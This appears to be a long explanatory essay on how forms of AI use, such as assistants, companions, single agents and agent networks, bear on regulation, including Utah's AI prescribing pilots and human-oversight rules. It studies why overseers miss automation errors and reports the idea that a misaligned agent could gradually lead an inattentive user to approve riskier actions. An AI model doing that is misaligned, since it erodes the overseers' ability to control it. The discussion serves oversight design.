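People hardly noticed the difference between the two agents. When 28 participants who had used both ranked the results without knowing which was which, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. As Baronchelli points out, people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference, so users probably couldn't make up for a weak model with better instructions.

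The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and Anthropic hadn't made the market especially competitive. A business would have a stronger incentive to let its agent exploit a weak opponent. Cheaper and better models might not close the gap, because an agent's bargaining power depends on how it compares with the other side's agent. If paid personal agents ran on stronger models than free ones, people who couldn't afford the paid ones might pay slightly more for everything without realizing it.

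Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel, in which employees at six offices each gave away a book. They spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and then their agents traded on an open floor. Participants and their agents also ranked the same 10 books, to test how well the agents could predict their users' preferences. The agents' rankings agreed with their users' on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

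Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it leaves a lot of room for bad trades. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users, not because they traded badly. In the earlier *Project Deal*, an agent likewise bought a man a snowboard identical to one he already owned. When Anthropic reran the book market dozens of times with different models and instructions, how well an agent negotiated again depended more on its model than on its instructions.

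People who use no agent might do even worse. Baronchelli cites a study by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants chose between similar products or academic papers. The assistants favored those described by an AI more than human judges did. If employers use agents to read job applications, applicants who write their own may be at a disadvantage.

### Losing influence without a takeover

The harm could also be much larger than a few dollars lost on a bicycle. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control over their societies if AI did most of the work that companies, governments and other institutions now need people for. They argue this could happen even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

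Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's labor and cooperation, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

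In the American economy, about 60% of GDP pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People can buy coffee mostly because they earn money by doing useful work. If AI did the work, far less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A manager might dislike this and still go along with it, because a company that had people check everything would fall behind its rivals. Hiring a person also involves payroll taxes, a minimum wage and safety rules, few of which apply to software. Once people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, which makes employers need AI even more.

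Culture has also depended on people, because ideas spread through them. An ideology that ruined its followers therefore tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on much of what people read. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users can now use a few lines of text to get other companies' models to imitate it.

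Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a government that lived on taxes from AI profits. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began.

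These changes would make each other harder to resist. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would replace lost wages, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. AI companies could also spend part of their profits on lobbying against such taxes.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are rich but decide very little. In the worse one, they can't outbid AI-run businesses for land and energy and may eventually die out.

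### Would people let it happen?

One objection is that people have worried about machines for centuries, yet technology has generally made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people were still needed for the rest. This reply is good if AI eventually becomes better than people at nearly all work. If people are still needed for a fair share of it, history is a better guide and the argument is much weaker.

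People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that anyone who held back would lose business or military power to those who didn't, and that a booming economy could hide the loss of influence. But governments have often restricted profitable practices, including child labor, despite competition from abroad. Voters also still have power while institutions need them, so the danger seems greatest if they wait to act until that need has mostly gone.

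Retired people are a partial counterexample to the argument. Most of them do no paid work, yet companies compete for their savings and politicians for their votes. So people can keep their influence through property and law after institutions stop needing their labor. However, retirees live among workers who expect to retire and want to keep the same laws. Nobody knows how well those laws would protect people if institutions needed almost nobody's labor.

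Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have on each other can work against people as easily as it can protect them. Governments regulate companies, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues also think that aligning each AI system with its owner wouldn't be enough, since every system could do what its owner asked while society moved away from what people want. Still, well-aligned AI could help people notice this and agree on limits. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI could mediate disputes and monitor agreements, which would make it easier for rivals to accept the same limits.

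*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing while people lose power. That assumption is doubtful if the losses are severe, because AI companies need chip factories, electricity and paying customers, and a society in turmoil might stop providing them. The assumption is more plausible in the milder outcome, in which the economy thrives.

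Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They suggest at least measuring it, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major company decisions AI makes. If all of these rose substantially while laws and public spending still followed what voters wanted, that would be evidence against their argument.

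### General ability spread across a network

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that AI agents are already forming their own economy by accident. They call this economy "permeable", meaning that little separates it from the human economy, so a crash among agents could spread to people's savings and jobs.

Tomašev and others suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that can together do what none of them can do alone. One agent might be good at research, another at programming and a third at negotiating, and they could buy each other's services. Developers could miss the dangerous abilities of such a network because they usually test one model at a time. Drexler's collection of bounded services could turn into a network of this kind.

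A patchwork could develop slowly as agents gained skills, or suddenly when someone introduced a better way of dividing work among them. In an invented example, each of ten agents can do 30% of the tasks that skilled people do, and their skills are unrelated. There is then at least one capable agent for about 97% of the tasks (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the program that assigns the work picks a capable agent for 60% of those tasks, the network completes 58% of all the tasks. If an update raises that 60% to 95%, the network completes 92%, although none of the agents has improved.

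Many real agents run on the same or similar models, so their skills overlap. If all ten agents could do only the same 30% of tasks, the network could do no more than one of them. Developers have also built single models with very broad abilities, which makes it less likely that general ability will first appear in a network of specialists. In *Worse Together*, a single agent did better than a team. But a network of general models might reach a dangerous ability before any one model does, and Anthropic's search for security flaws shows that agents working together can find flaws that agents working separately miss.

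A patchwork might also include people hired to do what the agents couldn't. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that including people would make the patchwork harder to contain and oversee, and that a patchwork AGI might go unrecognized at first. A company could look for one by giving its whole network of agents the tests it now gives single models, and repeating them whenever it changed how the network divides work. But if the agents belonged to hundreds of companies, no single company could test the whole network or shut it down.

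## Which rules fit which form, and can the path be chosen?

Most of today's AI laws fit one way of using AI and work badly for others. Few legislators had networks of agents in mind when they wrote these laws, though a government could order hundreds of companies to test their agents together.

| Form | Kind of rule | It works only if |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Human oversight, as in the EU's AI Act | Someone examines the output before it affects anyone |
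| Companion | Reminders and crisis procedures, as in California | Users step back when a message prompts them to |
| Cyborg coupling | Protection of brain data | The influence passes through a device that reads the nervous system |
| Single agent | Liability and limits on autonomy | Someone can control the agent or pay for the damage |
| Many agents | Identification | Each harm leads back to one agent and one responsible person |

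### Europe's oversight rule

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that analyze CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The current text requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, overrule their output and stop them safely (European Commission, *Article 14*). A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities can be exempt.

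These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. According to Cooley, that regulation came into force on July 27. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products.

Liu and colleagues think the act fails to consider agents because the EU adopted it before agents were common. That is a little harsh, since Article 14 says oversight must suit a system's "level of autonomy", so regulators could demand more oversight for an agent that rejects job applicants than for a program that ranks them for a recruiter. But Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, which the act defines mainly by their purpose, so most personal agents that shop or book tables fall outside it.

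One exemption does depend on the form. A system that only does preparatory work for a human decision can be exempt from the high-risk category, although its developer still has to register it. The exemption makes sense as long as the human really decides. If a recruiter stops reading the applications and relies on the system's summaries, the system is making much of the decision but is still formally exempt.

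### Why people monitor automation badly

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to trust a machine too much, but awareness probably won't help enough. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent this bias, and that it affects both novices and experts, whether they work alone or in teams.

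The last finding weakens the case for the two-person rule. If two checkers each missed 20% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% would get past both. But they look at the same match from the same machine, so they will often be fooled by the same resemblance, and the true figure could be much closer to 20%.

People are also bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Within about half an hour, they began to miss more of the jumps. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Parasuraman and two colleagues found in a 1993 flight simulation that people noticed 82% of an automated system's failures when its reliability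 varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. So as a system gets better and steadier, its overseers are likely to miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

If a legislator responds by requiring a person to approve every step, more errors could get through. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them wrong, and that its overseer has one hour a day. If the overseer checks only the 50 riskiest actions, they have 72 seconds for each. If those 50 include half the errors and the overseer catches 80% of them, they stop 4 errors. If they must approve all 1,000 actions, they have 3.6 seconds for each. If they catch a tenth of the errors at that speed, they stop 1, which is three fewer a day.

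Checking all 1,000 actions with the original care would take 20 hours. That may be worthwhile in a hospital, but in most businesses it would remove the reason for having an agent.

Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He also worried that such policies make flawed systems look acceptable. He proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that people can oversee it effectively. Airports already measure something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans and counting how many the screeners catch. A law on agents could likewise require overseers to catch a minimum share of planted errors. Unlike a rule about approvals, that standard would still be useful if the agent became ten times faster.

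### Reminders for people with companions

California's SB 243, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions such as customer-service bots. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

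The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, whether or not its maker sells it as a companion. That is sensible, because most of the British adults who used AI for company did so with general-purpose chatbots.

Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 go further. They would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, for adults as well as children, and a human to take over when a user mentions suicide. Providers would have to watch for signs of emotional dependence and intervene, and couldn't make dependence a design goal or obstruct users who want to leave. The ban on obstructing users would cover the companion apps that tried to make them feel guilty for saying goodbye.

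Timers and disclosures mostly help people who have lost track of time or forgotten that they are talking to software. Kirk's participants knew they were talking to an AI and became attached anyway, in sessions of five to ten minutes. Even the heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged only 28 minutes a day, so a three-hour reminder would probably never have appeared. Such a reminder could still help someone who talks to a companion all night, but we can't learn much about such people from either trial.

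The Chinese approach aims more directly at dependence, but a company has to analyze its users' emotions to detect dependence, and it could use the same information to keep them talking. A 2025 Utah law takes almost the opposite approach by limiting what mental health chatbots may do with personal information, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. None of these measures deals directly with flattery, which can affect a user's judgment in a single conversation.

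### Brain data and its limits

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data that one of its headsets had recorded from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Montana and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2025, and Connecticut's took effect in July 2026. UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025.

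These laws fit implants and headsets better than most cyborg coupling, which needs no such device. California's definition of neural data excludes anything a company infers from non-neural sources. Headset signals showing that a writer is anxious therefore get special protection, but if a writing assistant infers the same thing from how the writer edits a sentence, that inference gets only the ordinary protection for personal data. UNESCO's recommendation also considers other data that can reveal mental states.

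Privacy rules also address only part of the problem. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, the writing assistant had no information about its users but still shifted their opinions through the sentences it suggested. A rule against that would have to govern the suggestions, for example by requiring the assistant's maker to test them for slant and publish the results.

### Who answers for an agent?

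An advantage of liability is that nobody has to predict how people will use agents, because courts act after the harm. The European Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but a newer directive on defective products covers software, and EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. The products directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses. It could therefore help someone whose defective agent deletes their family photographs, but not someone whose weak agent sells a bicycle too cheaply.

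Victims also have to find out whose agent harmed them. Liu and colleagues point to proposals by Chan and colleagues for agent identifiers and activity logs, and by South and colleagues for credentials that show what authority a person has given an agent. A restaurant could use these to find the customer whose agent had booked every table in town. They would help less when pricing programs settle on high prices without communicating, because it would be unclear whom to blame even though the programs' owners were known.

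Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, which would limit an agent before it does any harm. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its model, tools and setting. The developer would give an independent body a private copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent won't exceed that level. The body could be a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a company. The body would run its own tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes.

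If the developer later gave the agent a tool for editing databases, the certificate would no longer be valid, because the agent would face new situations in which it should ask for approval. The developer would have to renew the certificate, though a small change might need only a quick review. Other developers and agents could read it before working with the agent.

A certificate describes the role the developer designed for the user, but the user may behave differently. If a level 4 agent asks before every important action and its user approves everything by reflex, it works much like a level 5 agent. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned agent could exploit this by gradually getting an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. Certifiers could check records of real use, such as how long people take to approve requests and how often they refuse, and withdraw the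 certificate if users were approving requests without considering them.

Networks of agents are harder to certify. Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the same risk tier as its riskiest member. But five low-risk fishing agents can empty a lake, so that rule would miss dangers that come from combining agents.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is testing a rule that changes with the form of AI interaction. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The suspension lasts up to a year and can be extended. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health announced that it had permission to let an AI diagnose acne and write the first prescription. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that prices start at $4.99 a month.

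The AI looks at the patient's medical information and photographs of their face, and picks from a short list of approved creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills. It has to refuse or refer minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne.

According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them daily afterward. In the third, physicians check a sample every week. The state instead describes two independent physicians approving each prescription in the first stage, weekly reviews in the second, and monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions in the third. Within a year, the same product could go from an assistant that needs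 a physician's approval for every prescription to an agent that issues most prescriptions without a physician ever seeing them.

The state says pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule". To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and must never have missed a "hard stop", a case it should have refused. Any severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and puts physicians back in charge of every prescription.

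Physicians have objected to this kind of arrangement since Utah's first pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but the board was worried about what came after. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, raised the same objection in a letter to the state, warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

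#### What should allow the AI to prescribe first and answer later?

Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. If physicians agreed with 96 of the first 100 patients' prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 90% and 99%. So 100 patients are too few to show that the AI meets the 95% standard, although the state mentions "hundreds of cases".

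Agreement is also a crude measure, because it counts a preference for one cream over another the same as a dangerous mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes a better measure, in which Doctronic rated every disagreement by its risk to the patient. In the first three months, none of the reported cases was worse than "minor-to-moderate". Nolla's pilot should set a separate limit for serious disagreements.

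A physician who sees the AI's choice first may also accept it too readily. For at least some patients, physicians should decide before seeing it. Their decisions would show how often two physicians agree with each other. If two physicians agree only 90% of the time, 96% agreement with the AI suggests that physicians are deferring to it.

The state could plant errors here too. Suppose it slips 20 clearly wrong prescriptions into the queue and physicians approve 6 of them. They are missing 30% of errors, so if they object to 4 in 100 real prescriptions, the true number of bad ones is probably closer to 6 in 100.

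#### What should allow physicians to stop checking everyone?

Ruling out rare harms takes far more patients. If none of the first 600 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 200. (When an event hasn't occurred in *n* cases, the upper limit on its rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*.) Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients without serious harm. 600 patients may be enough for an acne cream, whose side effects mostly go away when the patient stops using it, but wouldn't be for flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that Utah has removed from the list Doctronic's AI can renew.

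The number of patients is also a poor measure of how much anyone has learned, because a popular app could sign up 500 people in a week, while acne creams usually take two or three months to work. Before the third stage, the state should wait to see how the earlier patients' skin responded and whether any of them turned out to have a different condition. It should also compare them with similar patients who saw a physician or were still waiting for an appointment. Three months into the Doctronic pilot, the state had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had put off measuring most of them until later phases. If a pilot is supposed to justify removing physicians, the state should take those measurements before removing them.

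#### What would the sample catch?

Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 5 of them are seriously wrong. If a physician reviews a random tenth of the prescriptions, that sample will contain half an error on average. A physician who catches 80% of the errors in the sample would find at least one error in only about a third of months. Finding the first would take two and a half months on average, and by then the AI would have issued about 12 bad prescriptions. Patients' complaints might reveal the problem sooner, but only if the harm were obvious to them.

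Checking more of the unusual cases would help, as long as part of the sample stayed random so that the state could estimate the overall error rate. The pilot should also return to an earlier stage when it switches to a new model, because the old model's record may not apply, just as a new tool would invalidate an autonomy certificate. Utah has already made a similar correction to the Doctronic pilot. At first, 250 prescriptions in total made the whole list of drugs eligible for the second phase, but now each group of drugs needs its own 250.

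The law still treats all of this as a physician's work. Every prescription goes out under a physician's license, although in the third stage that physician may not have seen nine out of ten of them. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Utah requires the company to insure itself, and patients can still sue. But the health law professor Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled whether the company behind such an AI is responsible in the way a physician would be. The law professor Sara Gerke also asks whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration, a federal requirement that a state can't waive.

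ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from a group that drafts legislation for American states, makes a clearer distinction. It doesn't regulate software merely for advising a clinician who "retains independent authority" over the decision. Under such a rule, the first stage might count as advice, but the third would not. The rule has the same weakness as Europe's exemption for preparatory work, because a physician can retain authority without using it.

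### Can a society choose augmentation?

Utah is choosing how fast to remove people from one task. Some economists think governments could instead push AI toward working with people, and on a much larger scale.

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI researchers had focused too much on imitating people, which was the point of Alan Turing's test. An AI that imitates workers can replace them, while one that does what people can't makes their work more valuable. The trap is that workers who are easy to replace lose bargaining power and eventually political power, so they may be unable to change course later. Brynjolfsson thought engineers, managers and governments all had too much incentive to automate, partly because American tax law favors income from capital over income from work.

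In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed taxing labor and machines more equally, funding research on AI that complements workers, and giving government the expertise to judge such products. Health care and education would be natural places to start, because public money pays for much of the work. In a 2026 paper, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, they favored AI that creates new tasks for people with expertise.

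Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that effective American tax rates were at least 25% on labor and about 5% on equipment and software. Closing that gap would matter when a person working with AI costs about as much as AI alone. Suppose an insurer pays $20 to have a clerk with an AI assistant settle a claim, including $4 in taxes on the clerk's work, and $18 to have an AI do it alone. If the government dropped those taxes, using the clerk would cost $16 and be the cheaper option.

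A tax on the model would hardly matter when the costs are far apart. In TasteVal, an expert's attempt cost about 32 times as much as a model's, and with a 25% tax on the model it would still cost about 26 times as much. Taxes can therefore delay automation in a cyborg period, but they can't do much once the model is both better and far cheaper.

This is the main reason to think competition and cost will determine which path we take. Gwern's argument about firms that keep a person in the process also applies to countries, since a country that requires clerks may lose business to one that doesn't. The low satisfaction with Ming's question-asking model also suggests that some users don't want the kind of AI that would be good for them.

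Still, competition is much weaker in some kinds of work than in others. New Jersey has banned self-service gasoline since 1949, and its gas stations have survived because drivers can't easily import the service from abroad. The ban keeps people in a task without making them more productive, so it is hardly the augmentation that Brynjolfsson wanted. But it shows that a law can preserve a form of work for decades. Nursing, teaching and policing are local in the same way, while software and scientific research are easier to import.

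Developers can also change the form without any law. People delegated more to the same model in Claude Code than in chat, and the tutor that gave hints caused none of the harm that the tutor that gave answers did. A school district or hospital network that buys for thousands of people could insist on the version with hints, but individual customers probably won't, because they mostly choose what is easiest to use.

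Steering therefore looks feasible for much of ordinary work, and least feasible for AI research, where it matters most for catastrophic risk. That research happens inside a few companies that compete intensely, crosses borders easily, and produces results that are fairly easy to test. Keeping people in charge of it would probably take an agreement among those companies and their governments.

In *AI Pathways* (2025), the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit, used two scenarios for 2035 to imagine how such an agreement could turn out. In "Tool AI", societies hold back from building autonomous general systems and develop powerful tools that stay under human control. In "d/acc", many separate groups build decentralized technologies that favor defense over attack. The institute would welcome either future but didn't estimate how likely each was. The scenarios help show what would have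 to go right. "Tool AI", for instance, needs some way to stop people from turning tools into agents, which is what Auto-GPT's developer did.

### Measures that hold up if the forecast is wrong

A government that isn't sure it can steer which form prevails could put more effort into measures that are useful in any case, like the foundation's research on aligning the model itself. Incident reporting is the most obvious such measure. Utah's 24-hour reporting rule would work equally well for an AI that advises physicians and one that replaces them. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and its definition of an incident is the same whether people were chatting with the model or had given it a browser.

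In practice, incident reporting works better for some forms than others, because people have to notice an incident before they can report it. If an agent deletes a company's files, someone will report it. But nobody will file a report when a companion makes its user slightly less satisfied with their friends, or when a tool weakens a doctor's skills over several years. Finding those harms takes repeated surveys and tests of the same people, including tests without the AI.

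Regulators also need to know which form people are using. They now rely largely on what companies choose to publish, and the share of conversations counted as automated depends heavily on who defines automation. Utah's pilots suggest an alternative. The companies must file monthly reports on measures specified in their agreements, and the state audits them. For agents in general, a regulator could ask how long the agents run unattended, how many actions each overseer handles per hour, how often overseers refuse a request, and what share of planted errors they catch.

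Which rule applies could depend on those numbers. A company might be allowed to let an agent send payments if its overseers caught at least 80% of planted errors, but have to slow the agent down or narrow its permissions if they caught fewer. If faster agents overwhelmed their overseers, the restrictions would tighten without a new law. Companies would try to make the planted errors easy to spot, so an outside body would have to write them. Small firms might also find the procedure too expensive for low-risk uses.

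Some measures for a single form are still worth starting before anyone knows whether that form will prevail, if they take years to set up and would waste little if the forecast is wrong. Agent identification is a good candidate. Shops, banks and developers would have to agree on a common standard, which would be much harder once millions of incompatible agents were in use. If personal agents then fell out of use, the work on the standard would have wasted only some engineering time. Requiring a person to approve every action is much harder to justify this early, because companies would have to hire the overseers immediately, and the rule would fail if there were many fast agents, which is the situation it was meant for.
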